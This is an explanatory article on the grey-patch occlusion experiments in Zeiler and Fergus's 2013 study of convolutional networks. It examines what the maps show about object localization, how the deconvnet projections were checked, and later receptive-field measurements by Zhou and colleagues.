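# Occlusion experiments as early evidence that convolutional networks localize objects

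## What did researchers want to know about image classifiers in 2013?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "boat" or "Pomeranian". By 2013 the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the millions of numerical weights that determine how such a network behaves, so no programmer writes rules for what a boat looks like. These networks had quickly overtaken other methods. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where entrants sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues left the right label out of its five best guesses on 16.4% of the test images, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up.

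Researchers knew much less about why the networks did so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus of New York University complained that without some understanding of how the networks worked inside, researchers could improve the designs only by trial and error. The paper came out in November 2013 and again at a European computer vision conference in 2014. It presented a way to turn activity inside a network into pictures. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over an image and recorded the classifier's output to find out whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings.

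### From pixels to probabilities

The network in question has eight layers. Its input is a colour image 224 pixels on a side, which a computer stores as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer contains 96 filters, each a small block of weights 7 pixels high, 7 wide and three colours deep. To apply a filter at one position, the program multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the sum, until it has covered the image. For filter $k$ the response at grid position $(i,j)$ is

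$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{u=1}^{7}\sum_{v=1}^{7} w_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(2i+u,\;2j+v)$$

where $x_c$ is the image in colour $c$, $w_k$ holds the filter's weights and $b_k$ is a constant that training also sets. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map, here 110 by 110. A large number in it means that the image at that position resembles the pattern in the filter.

Two simple operations follow. Rectification replaces every negative response with zero, $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Max pooling then keeps only the largest response in each 3 by 3 window, with the windows two steps apart, which shrinks the map to 55 by 55. Pooling makes the network tolerant of small shifts, since a pattern can move a little within the window and leave the result unchanged. (The first two layers also rescale the responses across feature maps, a step known as contrast normalization.)

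Layer 2 does the same with 256 filters, applied to the 96 feature maps instead of the three colours. Layers 3 to 5 use 3 by 3 filters to produce 384, 384 and 256 maps. The patterns become more complex with each layer because each works on the output of the one below. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and colour edges in layer 2, textures and printed text in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole keyboards and dogs in layer 5.

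After a last round of pooling there remain 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells. These are still maps in the ordinary sense, with neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart on the original image. The next layer reads all $6 \times 6 \times 256 = 9{,}216$ numbers as one long list. It is fully connected, meaning that each of its 4,096 units has a separate weight for every entry in the list. Another layer of 4,096 units follows, and then the output layer, which computes a score $s_c$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

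$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to one, so the probability of "boat" can drop either because the boat score fell or because another class's score rose. The outputs are only class probabilities, so they don't give the boat's location, even if the network has computed it.

### The boat or the water

The training data didn't include object locations either. Zeiler and Fergus used 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, each with a single label for the whole image. For each photograph, the training procedure computes a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks, works out how each weight contributed to the penalty, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The penalty depends only on that probability, so if boats always appear with waves, a network can do as well by recognizing waves as by recognizing hulls.

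In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) asked how anyone could be sure that a "boat" classifier was responding to the boat when practically every boat in the collection sat on water. They proposed using many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats as counterexamples. Training a network to separate a thousand classes already provides some counterexamples, because a photograph of anything else on water counts against the boat label. It is hard to know whether it provides enough. Torralba and Efros did not test this, because a proper test would need a huge number of labelled, unbiased pictures.

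They did measure how much the standard image collections differed from one another. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. They then trained classifiers to find cars and tested them on pictures from the same collection and from others. Average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking pictures with a car above pictures without one, averaged 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. For the classifier trained on ImageNet, it fell from 57.4 to 34.4.

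These numbers justify suspicion, but they are not evidence about context (everything in the image outside the labelled object) in particular. When Torralba and Efros cropped the pictures down to the cars, a classifier could still identify which of five collections a picture came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Much of the difference between collections was therefore in the cars themselves. ImageNet tended to contain racing cars, and another collection tended to contain side views. In a separate test, Torralba and Efros mixed in car-free pictures from the other collections. Car detectors trained on three of the six collections lost 16 to 20% of their score, while the ImageNet detector lost nothing. All these classifiers predated the new networks and relied on hand-designed image features.

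The general worry was familiar by 2013, and *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) already treated it as common knowledge in computer vision. It was still unclear how far it applied to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Covering part of a picture is an attractive way to investigate this because it requires only the trained network and a photograph, not a new collection of photographs of lakes without boats.

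### Running the network backwards

The pictures in Zeiler and Fergus's paper come from a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus had proposed deconvnets with Graham Taylor in 2011 as a way to learn from unlabelled images. In the later paper, they use the deconvnet without training it, only to probe a network that has already been trained.

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass. The experimenter picks one strong activation, such as the largest in a layer 5 feature map, and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. Three steps then map the remaining activation back to the layer below.

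1. *Unpool.* Max pooling kept one response from each window and threw the others away, so nothing can reverse it exactly. During the forward pass, however, the program recorded which position in each window held the maximum. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The deconvnet puts the value back in the recorded position and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
2. *Rectify.* It sets any negative values to zero, on the grounds that the forward feature maps are never negative and a reconstruction of them should not be either.
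3. *Filter.* It applies the layer's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. Where the forward filter gathers a neighbourhood into one number, the transposed filter spreads one number back over the neighbourhood in proportion to the weights.

If $R_l$ is the reconstruction at layer $l$, $U_l$ the unpooling with that layer's switches, and $F_l$ the filters (Zeiler and Fergus label the two directions $F$ and $F^{T}$ in their diagram), one round of the procedure is

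$$R_{l-1} = F_l^{T}\,\max\bigl(0,\;U_l(R_l)\bigr)$$

Layers without pooling skip the first step. The rounds continue until they reach the pixels, and the resulting image is a deconvnet projection.

Zeiler and Fergus used their projections to improve Krizhevsky's design. They saw artefacts in layer 2 and traced them to the coarse four-pixel steps of the first layer. They shortened the steps to two pixels and cut the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7, and the five-guess error on the validation images fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. The projections could also show what a set of photographs had in common. The nine image regions that most strongly activated one layer 5 feature map looked unrelated until the projections showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. The network had therefore learned to register context, whether or not the later layers used it.

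Projections need to be interpreted with caution. The switches come from one photograph, so the projection inherits some of that photograph's layout and, as Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge, resembles a small piece of it. It also traces a single activation, while a classification depends on thousands. In addition, one design choice was based on how the pictures looked. The procedure is close to computing a gradient, the quantity behind a gradient saliency map, which shows how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. (Karen Simonyan and colleagues were working on such maps at the same time.) The deconvnet differs from the gradient mainly at the rectification step, where it zeroes negative values in the backward signal and ignores which units were inactive in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus tried the gradient's rule but dropped it because the pictures were much less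 clear. A clearer picture is not necessarily a more accurate account of the computation, so the projections needed a check from outside the method, which the grey square also provided.

### Three meanings of "localize"

Zeiler and Fergus concluded from the grey-square experiment that their model was localizing objects. "Localizing" can mean at least three different things, and each needs different evidence.

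Localizing an object can mean that the network's output depends on the object's pixels. For example, if the boat in a photograph is painted over, the probability of "boat" falls. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) tested a network trained to name scenes. They deleted segments from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the segment whose removal lowered the correct label's score least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. In 87% of bedroom pictures, the remaining segments included the bed.

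Localizing an object can also mean that units inside the network respond at its position, so that the feature map is high where a boat is, for example, and low elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues looked for such units by showing people the image regions that activated each unit most and asking what the regions had in common. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, they counted six units for lamps and nine for people, although none of the training labels were for lamps or people. In the same layer of a comparison network trained on ImageNet, 15 of the 256 units were for dogs.

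Localizing an object can also mean returning its position, as a box or an outline that someone can compare with the true position. Zhou and colleagues got boxes from their scene network by marking the area where a unit's activity passed a threshold and labeling it with the name people had given the unit. The boxes required only one forward pass, but the threshold and the names came from outside the network.

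None of these claims guarantees the others. A program that labels an image "fire engine" when its average colour is red enough depends on the fire engine's pixels but doesn't record where they are. A unit may respond exactly at the boat while the later layers ignore its response. A program that draws a box in the middle of every photograph will often return the right position without examining any pixels, because photographers nearly always put the object in the centre, as Torralba and Efros point out. Zeiler and Fergus measured dependence on pixels when they recorded the fall in class probability.

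### Hiding and measuring before 2013

For decades, experimenters had been removing parts of images to see which ones mattered, mostly in studies of the brain. In the 1980s Charles Gross's group recorded from single cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region that object recognition depends on. They found an object that excited a cell, then used paper cut-outs to learn which of the object's features were responsible. Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, describes how his laboratory made this method systematic. The experimenters showed a monkey many model animals and plants, put the one that most excited the cell on a screen, and simplified the image step by step while monitoring the cell's firing. The simplest image that still produced the full response gave the cell's critical feature. For one cell, they reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with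 a projection underneath.

After identifying a cell's critical feature, Tanaka's group also altered it, and the results show why removal experiments need care. One cell responded to a pear-like shape, a rounded body with a smaller rounded head, but not to the body or the head alone. An experimenter who covered the head and saw the firing stop might have concluded that the cell detected heads, when it needed the combination.

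The Bubbles technique, which Gosselin and Schyns (2001) developed for human observers in *Bubbles*, reveals parts of an image instead of covering them. The observer sees a face, for example, only through randomly placed, soft-edged holes and has to judge its sex or expression. Over many trials, the experimenter relates the positions of the holes to the correct answers to map the regions that the judgement relied on. Gosselin (2017), in *Fifteen years of research in high-level vision with classification images*, called the technique a brute-force method applicable to any measurable response. Because it reveals several places at once, it can in principle detect combinations of the kind that Tanaka's cell required, which a single moving square would miss.

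In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed a machine learning counterpart that was not specific to images. They explained a classifier's prediction by comparing it with the one it would make without knowing the value of one input feature. Most classifiers cannot accept a missing value, so the two researchers averaged the prediction over the values the feature might have taken. Covering part of an image with a grey square is a cruder solution, since it replaces the missing values with one particular value.

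Zeiler and Fergus cite none of this work and show no sign of having built on it. But a year later, Zhou and colleagues named Tanaka's experiments as an inspiration for their simplified images.

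## How was the grey-patch experiment done, and what did it show?

Zeiler and Fergus covered one part of a test photograph with a grey square and ran the trained classifier on the result. They repeated this with the square in different positions until it had covered every part of the photograph. The network's weights stayed the same throughout, so any change in the output was due to the square.

### From patch positions to a map

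The square is the patch, and whatever replaces the pixels beneath it is the fill, here a uniform grey $g$. Let $P_{a,b}$ be the set of pixels that the patch covers when it is in row $a$ and column $b$ of its grid of positions. If $x_c(u,v)$ is the value of the photograph in colour $c$ at pixel $(u,v)$, the covered photograph is

$$x^{(a,b)}_c(u,v) = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } (u,v)\in P_{a,b} \\ x_c(u,v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

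The classifier turns each covered photograph into a thousand probabilities. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class $t$ and plotted it at the position of the patch:

$$M(a,b) = p_t\bigl(x^{(a,b)}\bigr)$$

The resulting picture, $M$, is an occlusion map. It shows the probability that remains, so the important regions are the ones with low values. They appear blue in the 2013 figure. Later tools usually plot the drop instead,

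$$D(a,b) = p_t(x) - M(a,b)$$

which is high where $M$ is low. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) already describes the method in this way, as a heat map of changes that marks the important areas. Anyone who reads the 2013 maps as if they showed the drop will get them backwards and conclude that the network relied on the background. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) includes a warning on this point: the colour at a region stands for the result with that region hidden.

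A map of $D$ does not show the starting probability, so a drop of 0.2 looks the same whether the probability started at 0.9 or at 0.25. A map of $M$ shows the level of the output, but a reader needs the starting probability $p_t(x)$ to tell whether covering a region lowered or raised it. Zeiler and Fergus do not print the starting probabilities, although the colour scales give a rough idea of them.

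Zeiler and Fergus made a second map from the same runs. At each patch position, it shows the label that came out on top:

$$L(a,b) = \arg\max_j \; p_j\bigl(x^{(a,b)}\bigr)$$

The two maps can disagree about how much a region matters. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.55, $M$ changes a great deal and $L$ does not change at all, because no other class can have more than 0.45. If the correct class starts only just ahead of a rival, a slight fall is enough to change the label. (The figure's remaining columns follow one feature map in layer 5, which Zeiler and Fergus used to check their deconvnet projections.)

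### A dog, a wheel and another dog

The published figure covers three photographs. A longer version in Zeiler's New York University thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), adds a fourth, of an ambulance. The table gives the lowest and highest marks on each colour scale, as far as the scales can be matched to the photographs, and every label that ranked first at one or more patch positions.

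| Correct label | Marks on the probability scale | Where the patch had most effect | Labels that came out on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | 0.1 to 0.9 | The dog's face | Pomeranian, tennis ball, keeshond, Pekinese |
| Car wheel | 0.1 to 0.7 | The wheel | Car wheel, racer, cab, police van |
| Afghan hound | 0.05 to 0.25 | The dog | Afghan hound, vizsla, Irish setter, Gordon setter, Australian terrier, fur coat, neck brace, academic gown, mortarboard, ice lolly |
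| Ambulance (thesis only) | 0.1 to 0.9 | Many parts of the vehicle | Ambulance, fire engine |

The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. At most patch positions, the top label remained "Pomeranian". When the patch covered the dog's face but not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball". Although this is a mistake, the label names an object in the picture and is one of the thousand categories. The probabilities of all the categories sum to one, so "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball" cannot both have a high probability.

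The change of label was not a close call. Under the softmax function, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$\frac{p_{\text{dog}}}{p_{\text{ball}}} = e^{\,s_{\text{dog}}-s_{\text{ball}}}$$

If the probability of "Pomeranian" began at about 0.9, as the scale suggests, "tennis ball" had at most 0.1, and the dog's score was ahead by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Covering the face eliminated that lead by lowering the dog's score, raising the ball's, or both.

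In the second photograph, the labelled object is only part of a larger one. Text on the car excited the strongest feature map in layer 5, but the probability of "car wheel" fell most when the patch covered the wheel. The three other labels that ranked first are all whole vehicles. Presumably they took over where the patch hid the wheel and left the bodywork visible, although the list of labels alone is not enough to confirm this. A car is about as good a clue to the presence of a wheel as surroundings can provide, yet the network did not keep the probability of "car wheel" high when the wheel was hidden, as a network relying on such clues could have done.

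The third photograph contains several objects, including an Afghan hound and people's faces. The strongest feature map responded to the faces, while the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the patch covered the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps, not just the strongest.

The scale for this photograph is much lower than the others. Its highest mark is 0.25 and the next would have been 0.30, so if the scale spans the values in the map, the probability stayed below 0.30 at every patch position. Covering an unimportant corner should barely change the output, so the probability for the uncovered photograph was probably below 0.30 too. If so, other labels had more than 70% of the probability even with nothing covered. The patch still caused a large proportional drop, from at least 0.25 to 0.05 or less.

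When the top label starts with a low probability, small changes in the scores can alter the map of top labels. Suppose "Afghan hound" had a probability of 0.28 and a rival had 0.20. Their scores would differ by only $\ln 1.4 \approx 0.34$, less than a sixth of the lead that the patch had to overcome in the Pomeranian photograph. This may be why ten different labels came first, depending on the patch's position. Five are dog breeds, and four of the others are things people wear. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* treats the confusion with "ice lolly" as a sign that the image needs further investigation, but "ice lolly" is one of nine rivals, and none of them needed a high probability to come first.

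The ambulance example is less clear-cut than the three published ones. Zeiler notes that the front wheel excited the strongest feature map, but that the output depended on many parts of the vehicle. An occlusion map can therefore show a broad region of influence as well as a single spot, which a reader who sees only the published figure might not expect.

### What a reader would need to repeat it

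Zeiler and Fergus describe the procedure in a few sentences and a caption. The first column of their figure shows the patch on the photographs, but they do not give its width in pixels or the distance it moved between runs. Both affect the map. A wide patch, for example, hides more of the image at once and blurs the position of whatever mattered.

They also don't give the value of the grey. Before classifying a photograph, their program subtracts the average of all the training images, pixel by pixel, so only a grey close to that average reaches the first layer as values near zero. They don't say whether they added the patch before or after this subtraction. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* mentions black segments as an alternative to grey, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that Zhou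 and colleagues used patches of random pixel values.

Zeiler repeats the account of the experiment almost word for word in his doctoral thesis and adds no settings. The thesis also makes it unclear which network produced the maps. The conference paper describes the network with the redesigned first layer, but the corresponding thesis chapter describes one that keeps Krizhevsky's coarser first layer and has many more feature maps in layers 3 to 5. Yet for the three photographs that appear in both figures, the labels and colour scales are the same, including all ten labels for the Afghan hound in the same order. Two networks with different designs would hardly agree so closely, so Zeiler and Fergus probably used one set of maps in both places. If they did, one of the two texts describes the wrong network for its figure.

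The choice of photographs matters more than any of these settings. Elsewhere in the paper, Zeiler and Fergus say how they chose their examples. They show a "random subset" of feature maps, and in another experiment they use five randomly drawn pictures of dogs. For the patch experiment they refer only to "three test examples", which they may have drawn at random or picked as the clearest of many. They report no average over a larger set, and they write that the probability "drops significantly" without having carried out a statistical test.

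Even three photographs chosen at random would be weak evidence about photographs in general. If a share $q$ of all photographs failed to show the effect, the chance that three random ones would all show it is $(1-q)^3$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 63%. Three successes out of three are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with the effect being absent from more than half of all photographs. The examples do show that the effect exists, which may have been the aim of a first demonstration.

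### The price of one map

Computing time is one possible reason for showing so few examples, and it is easy to estimate. For an image $W$ pixels wide, a patch $k$ pixels wide and steps of $s$ pixels, the number of positions along one side is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{W-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

and the whole map takes $n^2$ forward passes, one for each position. Zeiler and Fergus's settings are unknown, so take a 35-pixel patch that moves 7 pixels at a time across their 224-pixel images. There are $(224-35)/7+1 = 28$ positions along each side, which makes $28^2 = 784$ forward passes. A map of the drop needs one more, for the uncovered photograph.

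The number of forward passes depends far more on the step size than on the patch size. With a step of one pixel, the same patch has 190 positions along each side, so the map takes 36,100 passes. Doubling the patch to 70 pixels while keeping the 7-pixel step only reduces the number from 784 to 529. A gradient saliency map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, regardless of image size.

With 7-pixel steps, neighbouring patch positions overlap heavily. The patch covers a pixel near the middle of the image in 25 of the 784 runs, but a corner pixel in only one. Something at the edge of a photograph therefore shows up in fewer cells of the map than it would in the centre.

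Making one map takes a few hundred passes, which is slow for someone who wants an answer at once but requires far less computation than training. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network by going through 1.3 million photographs 70 times, or 91 million forward passes, each with a backward pass as well. They report that this took about 12 days on a single graphics processor. At 784 passes each, maps for a thousand photographs would take 784,000 passes, less than 1% of that number, or under three hours on the same machine. Maps for all 50,000 validation photographs would take 39 million passes and about five days at most. Computing time therefore does not explain why there is no average over even a thousand photographs.

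### A strong conclusion and a weaker one

Immediately after describing the experiment, Zeiler and Fergus write that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". In the discussion at the end of the paper, they instead write that the network is "highly sensitive to local structure" and is "not just using broad scene context".

The later wording is a much weaker claim. A network that recognized boats by the strip of foam along the waterline would be highly sensitive to local structure without responding to the boat, so local structure need not belong to the object. The words "not just" also allow the network to use context, as long as it does not rely on context alone. Refuting the weaker claim would require showing that the output depended on the scene as a whole and hardly changed when the patch covered any one part. The three maps are evidence against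 that, at least for these photographs. The stronger claim needs a further argument that the influential pixels belong to the object and that depending on them amounts to locating it. The positions in an occlusion map come from the experimenter, who knows where the patch was on each run, not from any output of the network.

The question behind the experiment also changed. In an earlier version of the paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether the network was "truly classifying the object alone" or using the surrounding context. In the later version, they ask whether it is "truly identifying the location of the object" or "just using the surrounding context". The sentence that gives their answer is the same in both versions. A yes to the earlier question is harder to support, because any contribution from the surroundings would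 mean that the network was not using the object alone. To rule that out, Zeiler and Fergus would have had to show that covering the background made no difference, and they report no such measurement.

The earlier version also contains a bolder claim about context. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that their deconvnet projections reconstruct little of the background because it is "irrelevant to predicting the class". The same version describes the layer 5 feature map that responds to grass. In the conference paper, they kept this description but removed the remark about the background.

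## Did the patch experiment confirm what the deconvnet pictures showed?

Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey patch to check their deconvnet projections. A projection traces one strong activation back to the pixels and shows the pattern that supposedly caused it. If the projection is right, covering that part of the photograph should weaken the activation. The check needed hardly any extra computation, because a forward pass already computes every feature map to get the class probabilities.

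### One feature map under the patch

For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus picked the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. They followed that one map as the patch moved, and at each patch position they added up its activity over the whole grid. If $h_k(i,j;x)$ is the response of map $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$ to image $x$, and $k^*$ is the chosen map, they recorded

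$$A(a,b) = \sum_{i,j} h_{k^*}\bigl(i,j;\,x^{(a,b)}\bigr)$$

They plotted $A$ the same way as the class probability, so blue again marks the places where covering the image lowered $A$ the most. Next to this plot they put the map's projection for the same photograph. For the Pomeranian, the projection showed the dog's face, and the activity fell when the patch covered the face. They report a strong drop in activity whenever the patch covered the region that appears in the projection.

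From this, Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and said the result validated the other projections in the paper. They had already drawn this inference in the November 2013 version, but they rely on it more heavily in the conference version. There they admit that a projection shows a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer, then cite the patch result as evidence that the projections are still accurate. The patch test also followed only one map at a time, however, so it cannot make up for that limitation.

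The inference extends from a few feature maps to many. The other projections show the strongest activations of many maps in layers 2 to 5, and how maps in all five convolutional layers changed during training. Those five layers contain 1,376 feature maps. Zeiler and Fergus tested at most three, all from layer 5 of the trained network, and had chosen each for the strength of its response. (The ambulance example in Zeiler's thesis adds a fourth.) They judged the agreement by eye and did not compute an overlap or a correlation.

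### What disagreement would have looked like

The patch experiment could have shown that a projection was wrong. For example, the projection for the car would have been wrong if it had shown the text on the bodywork but covering that text had not changed the map's activity, or if the activity had fallen only when the patch covered a headlight.

Some agreement, however, was bound to occur whatever the network had learned. A unit in a convolutional layer depends only on a limited window of the image, its receptive field, and nothing outside the window can affect it. The width $r$ of the window follows from the design alone. If layer $l$ has filters or pooling windows $k_l$ wide that move $s_l$ steps at a time, then

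$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l-1)\,d_{l-1}, \qquad d_l = s_l\,d_{l-1}$$

where $d_l$ is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units, and $r_0=d_0=1$. For Zeiler and Fergus's network this gives 27 pixels in layer 2 and 139 in layer 5, before the last pooling step. A projection stays inside the same window, because the transposed filters spread the signal over exactly the pixels that the forward filters gathered it from. So when a layer 5 map responds mainly at one spot, both the projection and the fall in activity must lie within the same 139 pixels, on an image 224 pixels wide. A network with random weights would pass the test to that degree of precision. Only agreement within the window is evidence for the projection.

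The test would have been hard to apply in layer 2, because a patch wider than 27 pixels can hide a unit's whole window. The unit's activity then changes in the same way whether the projection is right or wrong.

It would have helped if Zeiler and Fergus had also projected another unit at the same position and checked whether that picture matched the fall in activity equally well, but they report no such control. Mahendran and Vedaldi later found in *Salient deconvolutional networks* that projecting a random unit barely changed the picture, and *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) describes deconvnet images as partial copies of the input.

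The patch experiment also can show where the pattern that excites a unit is, but not what the pattern is. The projections for dogs exaggerate the eyes and nose. A patch over the face hides the eyes, nose, fur colour and head outline all at once, so the unit might be responding to any of them. Checking the pattern itself would have required changing the eyes and leaving everything else alone, much as Tanaka's group altered parts of a shape while recording from a cell. Zeiler and Fergus report neither this test nor another they might have run, feeding the projection back into the network to see whether it excited the unit.

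### Text and wheels, faces and dogs

In one of the other two photographs, the strongest map was sensitive to text, while the classifier was sensitive to the wheel. In the other, the map was sensitive to people's faces and the classifier to the dog.

A network with a simpler final stage makes it easier to see why this is no contradiction. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* describes networks that average each of the last feature maps over all positions and compute the class scores directly from the averages. With $H_k$ for the average activity of map $k$, and leaving out a constant, the score for class $c$ is

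$$s_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,H_k$$

A map can be very active and still contribute little to a class score, because its contribution is its average activity multiplied by a weight. For example, a text map with an average activity of 50 and a weight of 0.02 for "car wheel" would add 1 to the score, while a wheel map with an average of 20 and a weight of 0.3 would add 6. When *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) ranks units by these weights, units for dogs' faces and body fur rank high for "Lakeland terrier", and units for sofas, tables and fireplaces rank high for "living room".

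Even a large contribution may leave the probability unchanged. What matters for the choice between two classes is the difference between their scores:

$$s_c - s_j = \sum_k (w_{ck}-w_{jk})\,H_k$$

If text on bodywork is equally good evidence for "car wheel", "racer" and "police van", covering it lowers all three scores together and leaves the probabilities roughly unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus's network has fully connected layers between the maps and the scores, so its scores do not divide neatly into a separate contribution from each map. But each score depends on all 256 maps, and the most active map is not necessarily the most influential.

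The match in the Pomeranian photograph therefore does not show that the strongest map mattered to the classification. The map and the classifier both depended on the dog's face, but the patch removed the face from the input of every map at once. Testing whether this map mattered would require setting its activity to zero while leaving the photograph unchanged.

The mismatches are useful evidence that the grey square's effect depended at least partly on what it covered. In the third photograph, the map's activity fell when the square covered the faces, while the class probability fell when it covered the dog. If the square simply disrupted the network, and did so most at certain positions, both should have fallen at the same positions.

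### Measuring what a unit depends on

A year later Zhou and colleagues used occlusion to measure receptive fields without any projections. They presented the method as simpler than a deconvnet and easy to apply to other convolutional networks. They applied it to their scene network, trained on 2.4 million images of 205 kinds of scene, and to an ImageNet network for comparison. Both networks used Krizhevsky's design.

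For each unit, they searched 200,000 images for the ones that activated it most strongly. They made about 5,000 copies of each of these images, placing an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels at a different position in each copy, at intervals of three pixels. They ran the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed from its value on the original image, which gave a discrepancy map. They then centred each map on the position of the unit's strongest response and averaged the maps. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to one photograph, which Zeiler and Fergus could not do with single examples.

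The measured fields turned out much smaller than the design allows. The table gives the width in pixels, assuming a square field.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| 2, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| 3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| 4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
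| 5, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the last row, the measured field of the scene network covers about 14% of the theoretical area. The exact widths depend on the cut-off for counting a change as real, which Zhou and colleagues do not give. A small patch may also fail to reveal a region that the unit uses if the unit can get the same information from elsewhere in the picture. Still, the two networks' widths agree to within two pixels in every layer, although one network learned from scenes and the other mostly from single objects. This suggests that the widths depend more on the network's design than on what it learned.

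Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) give a mathematical reason to expect such shrinkage in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Many more routes through the layers lead to the unit from a pixel in the middle of the window than from one at the edge. In a one-dimensional stack of $n$ layers with filters two pixels wide, the number of routes from pixel $t$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$. With ten layers, the window is 11 pixels wide, and the middle pixel has 252 routes while each end pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, influence is proportional to the number of routes, so it approaches a bell curve as layers accumulate. The width of the curve grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the width of the window grows with $n$. Luo and colleagues show that random weights give the same shape on average. They also found that the effective field grows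 somewhat during training.

This also matters for the 2013 test, because a unit that depends mostly on the middle of its window will usually weaken most when the middle is covered. A projection passes back through the same filters, so it should also favour the middle. The occlusion result and the projection can therefore agree more closely than the 139-pixel limit requires, even if the projection shows the wrong pattern. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their measured fields with projections, so their work offers an alternative to the deconvnet but does not test it.

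Researchers still estimate receptive fields by occlusion. In *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one network on images and another on recordings from about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, so that matching pairs gave similar outputs. They then moved a soft-edged spot across each image in two-pixel steps and mapped the change in the image network's features. The spot faded the picture towards the local average brightness, which avoided the sharp artificial edges of a square patch. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and counted any region above 0.6 as influential, so every image would yield at least one. On average they found about six regions per image, together covering about 5% of its area. They call the result a receptive field, but it is closer to Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion maps,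 because it shows what mattered in one picture and not what a single unit depends on across many.

### From places to names

To learn what each unit responds to, and not just where, Zhou and colleagues used its measured receptive field to cut out the part of each image that influenced it. They showed online workers the 60 strongest examples for each unit, and the workers named the common theme and marked the examples that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their examples. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects.

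The images that activate a unit most strongly can give a misleading idea of it, as Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed with Krizhevsky's network in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used the images' ImageNet labels to approximate the workers' judgements. For one unit in layer 6, 59 of the 60 strongest images showed monarch butterflies, so it easily passed the 75% standard. But 72 of the collection's 1,241 monarch images did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above it did not show monarchs.

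The 99% sounds worse than it is, because monarchs were so rare among the 721,536 images. If a unit responded to every monarch and to just 1% of the other images, about 85% of its responses would still be to images without monarchs. Testing with equal numbers of images with and without the object avoids this problem. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a unit in a scene network that responded much more strongly to 1,000 pictures of aeroplanes than to 1,000 pictures without them. The missed monarchs are a more serious problem, since their rarity does not explain why the unit missed them. They also matter for interpreting the deconvnet pictures, which Zeiler and Fergus made from the nine strongest activations of each map. Even a perfectly accurate projection of those nine would not show how the map responds to everything else.

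Zhou and colleagues also looked at the output of the whole scene network, using the simplified images described earlier. They started with photographs in which people had outlined every object. They removed objects by editing the image's gradients, which can blend a change into its surroundings, rather than by pasting in a plain colour. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom images, but walls remained in only 28% and windows in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of the art galleries, and bookcases in 96% of the bookstores.

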